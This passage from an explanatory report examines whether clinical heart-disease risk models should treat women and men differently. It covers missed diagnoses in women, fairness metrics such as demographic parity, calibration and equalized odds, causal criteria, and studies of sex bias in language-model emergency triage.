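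The older test had missed 401 of 2,010 type 1 heart attacks in women (20%) and 114 of 3,018 in men (4%). The share for women is far below the 50% in Edinburgh, but it is more reliable because the trial was much larger and most of its hospitals had used a cut-off of 40 with the older test instead of 50. It may still be too low. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers could have missed type 1 heart attacks in women, who had angiography about half as often as men.

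Despite the increase in diagnoses, the trial found no clear change in women's outcomes. Before the switch, 18% of women with heart-muscle injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the two periods, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33) for women and 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01) for men.

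One likely reason is that treatment lagged behind diagnosis. Even after the switch, 53% of women with a type 1 heart attack had angiography, compared with 73% of men. The cardiologist Sharonne Hayes told TCTMD in *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury* that a better test doesn't help patients if doctors don't use it to improve care. Another likely reason is that the older test would already have identified 71% of the women with injury, so a benefit to the other 29% would have been hard to see in the total.

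High-STEACS changed the test and the cut-offs together, so it can't show the effect of separate cut-offs alone. Of the 1,470 women with newly identified injury, 901 had levels above 26 and would have tested positive on the new test even with a shared cut-off. The other 569 tested positive only because the cut-off for women was lower. Their risk over the next year was nearly the same as that of the 901 (13.0% against 13.4%), which suggests that doctors should not ignore levels between 16 and 26 in women.

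The benefit also depends on which test the laboratory uses. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, a review, describes a study of 2,734 patients that used a test for a different form of the protein, troponin T. Separate cut-offs for women and men changed the diagnosis of two women and one man. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I and Clinical Outcomes of Major Acute Cardiac Events* (2026) does associate sex-specific limits with better long-term outcomes. But the same analysis associates moderate obesity with a 68% lower hazard than normal weight. Obesity is very unlikely to protect patients that much, so other differences between them may be distorting both results.

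A Canadian trial called CODE-MI should give a clearer answer. It lowers the cut-off for women, but not for men, in hospitals that already use high-sensitivity tests. BiotechHunter's *Hs-cTn*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 24,000 participants and a completion date of March 2025. The investigators do not appear to have published the main results yet.

In August 2026, four cardiology organizations issued a new definition of a heart attack that uses separate limits for women and men to define heart-muscle injury (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*). According to HCPLive (2026), the task force's reason was that uniform limits systematically under-recognize injury in women.

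### How many missed heart attacks would close the gap?

In the invented population of 2,000 patients, the recorded rates were 56 heart attacks per 1,000 men and 35 per 1,000 women. If doctors miss some share of heart attacks, the true rate is:

recorded rate / (1 − share missed)

Suppose doctors missed 30% of women's heart attacks and none of men's. The true rate in women would be 35 / 0.7, or 50 per 1,000, which closes most of the gap with the men's rate of 56. To close all of it, doctors would have to miss 37.5% of women's heart attacks (1 − 35/56). If they also missed some of men's, they would have to miss an even larger share of women's.

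Troponin studies cover only people who went to hospital and whose doctors suspected a heart attack. Some people never seek help because their heart attack is silent or feels like indigestion. Researchers in Rotterdam looked for these missed heart attacks by giving about 4,200 people aged 55 and over repeated electrocardiograms, which can show signs of an old heart attack. They estimated that 54% of women's heart attacks and 33% of men's had gone unrecognized. The table applies each set of miss rates to the invented population.

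| Source of the miss rates | Missed, women | Missed, men | True rate, women | True rate, men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records are complete | 0% | 0% | 35 | 56 | 0.63 |
| High-STEACS | 20% | 4% | 44 | 58 | 0.75 |
| Rotterdam | 54% | 33% | 76 | 84 | 0.90 |
| Edinburgh | 50% | 11% | 71 | 63 | 1.13 |

On the Edinburgh figures, women would have more heart attacks than men, so the whole gap could conceivably be an artefact. But the recorded gap in this population is fairly small. In Rotterdam, women's recorded rate was only 0.37 times men's, and counting silent heart attacks raised this to 0.53. The same correction would nearly close the small gap in this population, but it left much of the larger gap in Rotterdam.

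The real gap is largest in middle age. In the Tromsø figures, doctors would have to miss 81% of women's heart attacks at ages 50 to 54 to explain the whole gap, again assuming that they missed none of men's. The required share falls to 40% at ages 80 to 84 and 14% at 90 to 94. Missed diagnoses could plausibly account for the entire gap among the very old, but nobody has measured a miss rate near the 81% required at ages 50 to 54.

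Deaths are harder to overlook than heart attacks. In 2023, coronary heart disease killed American women at half the rate of men. For missed disease to explain that whole gap, doctors would have had to attribute half of women's coronary deaths to something else. Doctors do make mistakes on death certificates, particularly for old people who die at home. However, if women received worse treatment, more of them would die of coronary disease, which would make the gap in deaths smaller than the gap in disease.

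Scans can also reveal missed heart attacks, because they show the scars left in the heart muscle. In an American study, researchers used magnetic resonance imaging on 1,840 people from the general population and found scars in 12.9% of the men and 2.5% of the women. Doctors had missed most of the heart attacks that caused these scars. Women's heart attacks may leave smaller scars that are harder to detect, but scans would have to miss most of them to explain a fivefold difference.

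The records probably understate women's heart disease by enough to matter for a risk model. But women's true rates are almost certainly still lower than men's at the ages when doctors first consider prescribing a statin.

### Two assumptions about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian explain why people who look at the same records can want opposite constraints. They distinguish what a decision-maker cares about, here a patient's true risk, from the measurements that stand in for it, here the medical record.

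One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are roughly right. Two patients with the same recorded risk then have about the same true risk, and a fair clinic treats them alike. This justifies a single threshold on calibrated risk. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't truly differ, so any recorded difference comes from data collection. A fair clinic should then correct for that difference, which justifies demographic parity.

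Each constraint does harm if its assumption is false. If men and women actually have equal rates of disease, using a single threshold repeats doctors' errors on new patients. If the records are right, parity means treating a woman at 2% risk and turning away a man at 6%. Friedler and colleagues argue that data can't settle the choice, because it depends on a belief about something nobody can observe directly.

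Heart attacks are easier to verify than job applicants' potential because they leave scars, raise troponin and kill people. When researchers check the records against this evidence, they find that the recorded gap between women and men is partly real and partly false. Uncorrected scores treat the whole gap as real, and equal flag rates treat none of it as real, so a developer has no reason to expect either to be right.

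### Does parity find the women whom doctors missed?

Even if doctors miss many heart attacks in women, parity may not help the women concerned. It depends on whose heart attacks they miss.

Suppose doctors miss 30% of heart attacks in women at every level of risk. In the invented population, 700 women had a recorded risk of 2%, 250 had 6% and 50 had 12%. Their true risks would be 2.9%, 8.6% and 17.1%, so a 5% threshold would still select the same 300 women. In a real population, with a full range of risks, women with a recorded risk between 3.5% and 5% would also qualify for treatment once their risk was corrected. A developer who knew the miss rate could include them by dividing every woman's recorded risk by 0.7. Parity also lowers the threshold for women, but by an amount that depends on how many men the clinic flags, not on how many heart attacks doctors missed.

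Now suppose the missed heart attacks are concentrated in one kind of patient. Of the 700 women with a recorded risk of 2%, 150 tend to have breathlessness instead of chest pain. Doctors record 3 heart attacks among these 150 women and miss 15, so their true risk is 18 in 150, or 12%. Counting the missed heart attacks raises the total for all women from 35 to 50, so doctors have again missed 30%.

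The model can't distinguish these 150 women from the other 550 because all 700 have the same risk in the records. If the clinic achieves parity by treating 450 people of each sex, it picks the 150 additional women from these 700 effectively at random.

| | Single threshold, faulty records | Parity, faulty records | Single threshold, corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women treated | 300 | 450 | 450 |
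| Overlooked women treated (of 150) | 0 | 32 | 150 |
| Women's heart attacks covered (of 50) | 21 | 27 | 39 |

Parity happens to treat the right number of women in this example, but 118 of the 150 women it adds are the wrong ones. It also takes treatment away from 150 men at 6% risk. With corrected records and an input that distinguishes the overlooked women, such as breathlessness, the model would identify all 150 of them, and the clinic would keep treating the men. It would then treat 450 women and 600 men, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

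Parity does cover 6 more of women's heart attacks than doing nothing, and a developer can impose it today, while correcting records takes years and money. Parity works best when the missed cases are spread evenly, the true risks are distributed alike in both sexes, and nobody can improve the labels.

Better tests help more because they identify individual patients. The troponin studies found women who were ill, and those diagnoses can become training labels. The 2026 definition also includes objective criteria for silent heart attacks, which should help researchers count them consistently. Old records will still contain errors, so a developer who trains on them needs to know which troponin test each hospital used and when it switched.

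Better sampling means recruiting the patients whom doctors usually leave out. Straw and colleagues balanced their datasets by generating artificial female patients from real ones, but neither this nor their other remedies removed the gap in missed cases. An artificial patient halfway between two recorded women adds no information about women who never reached the dataset. Researchers could instead offer a scan to a random sample of people without a diagnosis, which would show how often doctors miss disease in each sex, and in which patients.

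Until someone does that, a developer can try a range of miss rates and see whether any plausible one changes who gets treatment. In the invented population, women with a recorded risk of 2% would reach the 5% threshold only if doctors were missing at least 60% of women's heart attacks. This assumes that doctors miss the same share of heart attacks in every group of women.

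## Which fairness tests suit a model in which sex matters?

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) identifies 63 fairness measures relevant to clinical models. Of these, 48 compare a model's performance across groups, which requires knowing who fell ill. The other 15, including demographic parity, do not use the outcome. Matos and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. Records of women's heart disease are only partly acceptable, and errors in them also affect any test that relies on them.

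### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

An accurate model with one threshold usually fails equal opportunity when fewer women than men are at high risk, as in the population of 2,000, even though this test seems a natural replacement for parity because it concerns only people with the disease.

This happens because people at low risk have heart attacks too. In the hypothetical clinic, 80 of the 100 women had a risk of 10%, and half of the women's 16 heart attacks happened among them. Only 50 men had that risk, and they had a fifth of the men's heart attacks. A threshold of 20% misses all of these patients, so sensitivity is lower for women even though the clinic applies the same threshold to everyone. Sensitivity depends on patients far from the threshold as well as on the threshold itself, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem of infra-marginality.

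The clinic could raise sensitivity among women to 80%, the same as among men, by also flagging a random 48 of the 80 women at 10% risk. Equalized odds would instead require it to flag 14 of those women and turn away 13 of the 50 men at 40% risk.

| | One threshold | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 20 | 68 | 34 |
| Men flagged | 50 | 50 | 37 |
| Sensitivity, women / men | 50% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 59% / 59% |
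| False positive rate, women / men | 14% / 40% | 66% / 40% | 29% / 29% |
| Flagged patients who have heart attacks, women / men | 40% / 40% | 19% / 40% | 28% / 40% |

Equal opportunity reverses the gaps in false positive rates and flag rates, so the clinic now flags more women than men although fewer women have heart attacks. The clinic could instead lower men's sensitivity to 50% by turning away 19 high-risk men, which would help nobody. Equalized odds removes both gaps in error rates, but the clinic flags about as many patients as before and covers 24 heart attacks instead of 28.

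Matos and colleagues advise against using equalized odds because it merges two kinds of error into one figure. They consider equal opportunity somewhat useful if developers also report other error rates, but warn that the result depends on a threshold that may have no clinical rationale.

### The impossibility results

No column of the table has equal figures in every row. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this is unavoidable for an imperfect model when base rates differ. Her proof uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease:

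false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If women and men have the same PPV and the same sensitivity, only the first bracket can differ. In the clinic it is 16/84 for women and 25/75 for men, so the men's false positive rate would have to be 1.75 times the women's. The same conflict appeared in real data from the 2022 telephone survey, where separate thresholds nearly equalized both error rates but widened the gap in PPV.

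Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores, without any threshold. They considered three requirements: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who fall ill have the same average score in each group, and so do people who stay healthy. Call those two averages x and y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, p:

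p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for women and men, but the right side differs if their base rates do. The only exception is a model that predicts perfectly, giving 100% to everyone who will fall ill and 0% to everyone else (x = 1 and y = 0).

*Towards Fair Predictions* describes this exception as a model that "always predicts true risk", but that description is too broad. The clinic's model predicts true risks, and its scores still averaged 25% for women who had heart attacks and 34% for men who did.

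A developer therefore has to choose between fairness tests. Statin guidelines recommend acting at a stated level of risk, so they work as intended only if the model's risk estimates are calibrated.

### Recalibration or equalized odds for statins

In 2022, a group of researchers compared the two options by refitting the Pooled Cohort Equations. They used records of 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running American studies, and divided the people into four groups by sex and race. They first trained an ordinary model, then made two alternatives. For one, they recalibrated the model's scores separately for each group. For the other, they retrained the model with a penalty for unequal error rates between groups at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. Under the guidelines of the time, doctors were to consider a statin above the lower threshold and a high-intensity statin above the higher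 one.

The researchers then estimated the real risk of patients whose score was exactly at each threshold.

| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Real risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor who applied the guidelines to the equalized-odds scores would start discussing statins when a patient's actual risk was about 4%, but would not offer the high-intensity dose until it was about 44%. The AUROC fell only from 0.827 to 0.822, so a developer who checked no other measure would have missed the problem.

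The penalty partly achieved its aim, reducing the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points at the 7.5% threshold. Recalibration increased the spread in false negative rates from 2.0 to 3.8 points, as one would expect from the impossibility results.

Recalibration also made the risk estimates for Black men less accurate at the 20% threshold. The ordinary model overestimated their risk by about 3 points, and the recalibrated one underestimated it by about 7. The researchers suspect that the sample was too small, since they had only 2,562 people for recalibrating all four groups. They also varied sex and race together, so the experiment can't show what equalized odds would do for sex alone. The results are still a strong reason to check a statin model's calibration in each sex at the thresholds where doctors act.

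### Ranking women against men

Calibration matters less when a clinic has a fixed number of places and takes patients in order of predicted risk. Who gets treatment then depends on the ranking, and a model can rank women well among themselves but wrongly rank them below men.

In June 2026, *Towards Fair Predictions* reported a test of PREVENT for this problem, using data on about 20,000 patients from American health systems. The researchers took pairs of patients in which one had a cardiovascular event before the other. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which PREVENT gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event first, and guessing would score 0.5.

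| PREVENT estimate | Two men | Two women | Man had the event first | Woman had the event first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Heart attack and stroke | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

PREVENT ranked risk more accurately among women than among men. In pairs of one woman and one man, its ranking was right more often when the man had the event first than when the woman did. The researchers warn that a clinic rationing care by these scores would wrongly put women behind men more often than the reverse, although they don't consider the disparity substantial.

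Some gap of this kind is normal when men's risk is higher. The hypothetical clinic's model is perfectly calibrated, but it ranks a man who has a heart attack above a woman who doesn't 83% of the time, and a woman who has one above a man who doesn't only 55% of the time, counting ties as half. PREVENT's 6-point gap is small by comparison. The researchers show mathematically that raising one sex's scores improves one of these figures and worsens the other. Matos and colleagues advise against several closely related ranking measures for now, because nobody has properly validated them in clinical use.

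### Equal rates among similar patients

Conditional parity requires equal flag rates only among patients who are alike in stated clinical respects, L:

P(flag | woman, L) = P(flag | man, L)

What conditional demographic parity permits depends on L, the set of factors on which men and women must match before their decisions are compared. If L is empty, the rule is ordinary demographic parity. If L is the patient's true risk, any single threshold satisfies the rule, since everyone with the same risk gets the same decision. If L is age, the rule still conflicts with accuracy, because Tromsø men in their early fifties had five times the heart-attack rate of women of that age. If L contains every PREVENT input except sex, PREVENT fails the test, because the 65-year-old woman at 4.4% risk and the matching man at 6.1% would have to get the same advice about statins.

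Matos and colleagues consider conditional parity especially relevant when other illnesses or biological differences justify different risk estimates. The developer has to assume that each variable in L is a legitimate reason for different treatment and that biased medical care hasn't distorted it. A cholesterol reading meets both conditions reasonably well, but a past referral to a cardiologist doesn't, because the Edinburgh doctors referred fewer women than men even after a blood test had detected a heart attack.

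The groups also shrink quickly as variables are added. Five age bands, two smoking categories and three levels each of blood pressure and cholesterol make 90 kinds of patient. The Cleveland dataset has an average of about three patients of each kind, counting men and women together.

### Causal tests

Sex can affect a diagnosis through biology, social life and medical care. Conditional parity can't separate these routes when one variable, such as cholesterol, lies on more than one of them. Causal criteria are meant to separate them.

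Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a patient's prediction to be the same as it would have been if the patient had belonged to the other group. Changing the sex entered in the record is not enough to test this, because sex also affects other traits. If a particular woman had been male, her hormones would have been different, and perhaps her HDL cholesterol and smoking too. In its basic form, the criterion does not allow sex to affect the prediction through any of these differences, which makes it about as drastic as demographic parity for a heart-disease model.

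*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) explains that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are different requirements. In the simplest causal diagram, where nothing influences both sex and the patient's measurements, a counterfactually fair model that uses only information sex doesn't affect also satisfies parity. But a model can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair.

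A developer could score patients by how many standard deviations their HDL is from the average for their sex. If HDL follows a bell curve in each sex, the scores have the same distribution in women and men, so demographic parity holds. Counterfactual fairness would also require that each patient would have had the same score if they had been the other sex. For a woman one standard deviation below the women's average, this means she would have been one below the men's average if she had been male, but her HDL might instead have been typical for a man. No data can settle this, even from an experiment that assigned sex at random, because nobody can observe the same person as both female and male.

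Researchers need a structural causal model to make claims about what would have happened to a patient under different circumstances. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes such a model as a set of equations, each of which calculates one variable from its direct causes and outside influences. Different equations can fit the same data and imply different answers.

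Path-specific fairness blocks some routes and leaves others open. For heart disease, the obvious choice is to let biology act and block medical care:

risk (female biology, care as a woman) = risk (female biology, care as a man)

The developer also has to decide whether predictions should reflect sex differences that arise from social life, such as differences in smoking. There is a good case for allowing this, since a smoker needs treatment whatever led her to smoke.

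The criterion should block only the part of the care route through which doctors affect what is recorded, because poor care can cause disease as well as hide it. If the criterion blocked the whole route, the model would predict the risk a woman would have had with a man's care, and would underestimate her actual risk if neglect had raised it.

In principle, this version suits heart disease better than any other criterion based on equality, because it keeps real differences in disease and removes diagnostic errors. It also needs the most assumptions. The diagram must include every important cause and assign each arrow to the right route, with no unmeasured confounding. The developer must also estimate what the records would have shown if doctors had investigated women as readily as men. That estimate requires the same miss rates as correcting the labels directly, so a developer who knows them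 may not need the causal criterion.

### Swapping the patient's sex

A simpler test changes only the sex in a patient's record and counts any change in the output as bias. It requires no equations, but it assumes that sex should have no effect once the rest of the record is the same. PREVENT would fail this test because it uses sex, even though sex makes its predictions more accurate by capturing real differences in risk that the other inputs don't.

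The test makes more sense for emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) wrote short descriptions of 9,346 visits to a Boston emergency department, then made a second version of each, changing the patient's sex and first name. They asked five language models, none among the strongest of late 2026, to assign each patient one of five urgency levels.

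| Model | Pairs with different answers | Woman rated less urgent ÷ man rated less urgent | Pairs with different answers after removing name, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews attributed up to 5% of differences to chance, so they concluded that all five models are sensitive to gender. The last column is a reason to doubt this. With the name, age and sex removed, the two versions should be the same text, so any difference between the answers must be noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, noise could account for every difference in the second column. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

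The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should favour women and men equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times. When name, age and sex were removed, the overall ratio was 1.00.

One possible defence is that men with chest pain are more likely than women to be having a heart attack. The results by age don't fit this well. Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, whereas men's excess risk of a heart attack is proportionally largest when they are young. But those ratios cover all complaints, not just chest pain, so they are only weak evidence against the defence. The experiment also doesn't show which version of a patient got the right urgency level.

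DeepSeek would have passed an audit for demographic parity. The shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points, within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable. At each urgency level, the shares of women and men whom the hospital later admitted differed by at most 1.3 points. Changes against women outnumbered changes against men by only about 4% of all pairs, too few to affect these group figures much.

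### Can language models tell when sex matters?

Young and Matthews also told the models not to let demographics influence their judgment. Gemini's ratio improved from 1.34 to 1.10, DeepSeek's barely changed, and GPT-4.1-Nano went from slightly disfavouring women to disfavouring men. An instruction to ignore sex may also make a model ignore it when it should matter, and a swap test can't detect that error.

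To measure this, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions for *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. One question of the first kind is about which headgear an American shop may forbid at work, where the law protects a hijab but not a baseball cap.

Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction between groups that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by that same number plus the number of times the model distinguished between groups when it shouldn't have. If a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the other 1,000, its difference awareness is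 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Among the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompting a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case. With such prompts, some models switched from correctly answering that women were over-represented in an occupation to answering that neither sex was.

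The questions don't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so the scores don't measure how a model would handle heart disease. But the same design would work well for a cardiac version. Half of the questions could be about the upper limit for troponin, which differs between women and men, and the other half about whether two patients with the same 6% risk should get different advice about a statin.

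### Tests based on consequences

A developer can also compare what happens to patients. Matos and colleagues found only one measure of this kind among the 63, net benefit calculated separately for each group. Per patient, it is:

sensitivity × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × w

The weight w is the odds at the treatment threshold. The clinic's threshold is 20%, so w is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. The table gives the net benefit per 100 patients under each rule.

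| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Equal opportunity | −1.0 | 12.5 |
| Equalized odds | 3.2 | 9.2 |

Under a single threshold, women's net benefit is lower than men's because fewer women have heart attacks to prevent, so it would make no sense to require the two figures to be equal. It is more useful to compare the net benefit of different rules within each sex. Equalized odds makes both sexes worse off, and equal opportunity leaves women worse off than if the clinic had treated none of them.

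Subgroup net benefit can also show whether a group attribute is worth including in a model. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) applies it to diabetes models developed and tested on 477,558 patients. Leaving out ethnicity made the model underestimate Asian patients' risk and lowered their net benefit by 32 points (confidence interval 16 to 49), compared with a total of 9,435 for the group.

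Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, explain why such gains can be small. They used survey data on about 18,000 American adults and a screening threshold of 1.5%. The model without race and ethnicity was badly calibrated, and Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1% had an actual risk of about 2%. But adding race and ethnicity did not change the screening decision for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. If a screening test costs $100, the average gain was worth about $1.50 per person, and about $7.70 per Asian person.

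Decisions change only for people near the threshold, where the benefits and harms of screening are almost equal, such as the 65-year-old woman in the PREVENT example, whose risk is 4.4%. If a sex-blind model recommended a statin to 1,000 women like her, net benefit at a 5% threshold would fall by about 6. Treating 1,000 women at 2% risk would lower it by about 32.

Coots and colleagues give an important exception, in which the health system can screen only the riskiest half of Americans. The cut-off would then be about 6%, far above the level at which screening becomes worthwhile, and using race and ethnicity would bring minority patients roughly ten times the benefit. Sex may also matter more for heart attacks than ethnicity does for diabetes, because a fivefold difference in risk, like the one in Tromsø, would move more patients across a threshold, and move them further, than a twofold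 difference.

A calculator for urinary tract infections in young children shows how far a fairness score and patients' outcomes can diverge. Its estimate helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable. In 2022, the developers replaced race in the calculator with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 292 children.

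| | With race | Without race | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity between Black and other children | 0.44 | 0.14 | < 0.0001 |
| Expected utility, all children | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | 0.54 |
| Gap in expected utility | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.44 |

Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new version came much closer to equal opportunity and changed the catheter recommendation for 77 of the children, about a quarter. But neither the average utility nor the gap between the groups changed significantly.

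The gap in utility halved, and the study may have been too small to tell whether that was chance, so the result doesn't establish that nothing changed. The two versions also differ in more than race. Anderson and colleagues based utility on the bill, about $900 for a basic emergency visit and $1,300 for one with a catheter, which leaves out the child's discomfort and any lasting harm from an untreated infection. A similar study of statins would need to put values on heart attacks and side effects themselves, because the cost of treating them is a poor measure of how much they matter to patients.

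## Is it fair to treat men and women differently in a risk model?

Fairness tests based on consequences require someone to decide how much a heart attack matters compared with a side effect, and whether it matters who suffers each. Two people who agree on every figure about heart disease can therefore disagree about whether a clinic should flag men more often than women.

### Need and harm

The simplest argument for using sex as a predictor is that care should depend on need. The need for a preventive drug depends on how much the patient would benefit, which depends mainly on risk. A woman and a man who both have a 6% risk need a statin equally, and a clinic treats them as equals by giving them the same advice. The clinic has to know their sex to estimate those risks accurately. More men than women then get prescriptions because men's risk is higher on average, just as more 70-year-olds than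 40-year-olds get them.

But need depends on harm as well as risk. Suppose women get worse care after a heart attack, so that a heart attack does 25% more harm to a woman than to a man. Preventing one in a woman is then worth more, so if the threshold is 5% for men, it should be 4% for women. The 65-year-old woman in the PREVENT example, whose risk is 4.4%, would then be above the threshold. If the premise is true, this is a reasonable case for two thresholds, but men and women would be flagged at the same rate only by chance.

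Parity also conflicts with non-maleficence, a doctor's duty not to harm patients. In the invented population of 2,000, parity with a fixed number of prescriptions meant taking statins from 150 men at 6% risk and giving them to 150 women at 2% risk, for whom the clinic considered the drug not worth taking. A defender of parity can reply that a single threshold harms people too, since 14 of the women's 35 heart attacks occur among those who don't get statins. The defender can also ask why a man who loses a prescription should have a better claim to it than a woman who never had one.

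Men's and women's heart attacks should count equally, but that doesn't justify demographic parity. Switching to parity covers 3 more heart attacks among women and 9 fewer among men, so it is justified only if preventing a woman's heart attack is worth at least three times as much as preventing a man's. A better argument for parity is the factual claim that the recorded risks are wrong because doctors miss heart disease in women.

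### Levelling down

A clinic can also reach parity by treating fewer men without treating more women. One objection is that this kind of equality makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "levelling down objection".

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe an imaginary model that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first flags more of the Black patients about whom the model is unsure, which causes some false alarms but finds more cancers. Eventually, flagging any more would reduce accuracy too much. The developer can then close the rest of the gap by changing some white patients from high risk to low risk, but doctors will miss some of those patients' cancers and no Black patient will benefit.

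Fairness software tends to do this because it is designed to find the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint, and changing uncertain predictions in both groups loses the least accuracy. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, on census data about income, imposing parity raised the selection rate for women and lowered it for men. Developers often report only the gap between the groups, which hides the loss. In the population of 2,000, software that maximized net benefit under parity would take statins away from 300 men, which is pure levelling down, because that scored better than any other way of equalizing the rates.

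A strict egalitarian, who values equality above everything else, can accept that result, but few people hold this view. Most egalitarians are pluralists. They count equality as one good among several, so they can say that levelling down makes a situation better in one respect but worse overall.

Levelling down can also be a useful tactic. In 2004, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A hospital could likewise refuse to use a heart model for anybody until it worked acceptably for women. But the tactic makes sense only as a temporary step towards a better outcome. Jackson, Mississippi, had no such aim when it closed its public swimming pools to everybody rather than desegregate them.

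Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up", in which the developer sets a minimum rate that every group must reach. In the census data, they achieved parity by raising women's selection rate and leaving men's unchanged, with a greater loss of accuracy. Levelling up works well when a higher rate is good in itself. For statins, it would mean treating 300 more women at 2% risk, and it had the lowest net benefit of the parity rules in that population.

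Requiring a minimum sensitivity is closer to what patients need, but it has a similar problem if the developer can only change the threshold. Raising women's sensitivity from 60% to 70% would require treating another 175 women at 2% risk, and women's net benefit would fall from 6.3 to 0.8. To raise sensitivity without that loss, the developer needs information that separates the women who will have heart attacks from those who won't.

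### Judging people by group averages

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which an employer who dislikes women won't hire them, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer has nothing against women but guesses an applicant's abilities from the average for her sex. Using sex in a risk model resembles statistical discrimination. The woman at 4.4% could complain that her clinic doesn't recommend a statin partly because *other* women seldom have heart attacks.

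On one popular account, statistical discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, even when the generalization it relies on is true. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, points out that this objection would apply to every algorithmic decision, since they all generalize. He notes that several philosophers deny that this failure can be what is essentially wrong with discrimination.

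The objection is especially awkward in medicine because nobody can measure one person's risk the way they measure blood pressure, as Paulus and Kent (2020) explain in *Predictably unequal*. A model estimates it from similar patients, and which patients count as similar depends on the model. Without sex as a predictor, the woman's estimate would still come from a group, but a larger one that includes men.

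Whether it is fair depends largely on what it means to treat someone as an individual. For the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, so a clinic that ignored sex would fail to treat its patients as individuals. Benjamin Eidelson argues that it means respecting people's autonomy by giving weight to the choices they have made and not presuming their choices from their group. His account explains why it is insulting to assume that a woman will leave her job to have children, but not insulting to estimate how her hormones affect her arteries. On his account, a clinic would also be wrong to withhold statins from a woman because women, on average, were less likely to keep taking them.

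Binns describes a more moderate view, in which how wrong it is to use a generalization depends on how many people it misjudges, who they are and what it would take to do better. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) adds that statistical discrimination may shrink or disappear with better information. For example, the woman near the threshold could have a scan for calcium in her coronary arteries. If the clinic could easily offer one but relies on her sex instead, her complaint has some force.

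Demographic parity does not resolve a woman's complaint that a model treated her differently because of her sex. It usually requires separate thresholds for men and women, which would make her sex matter more. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that no purely statistical criterion can establish whether a model treated someone a certain way because of their group.

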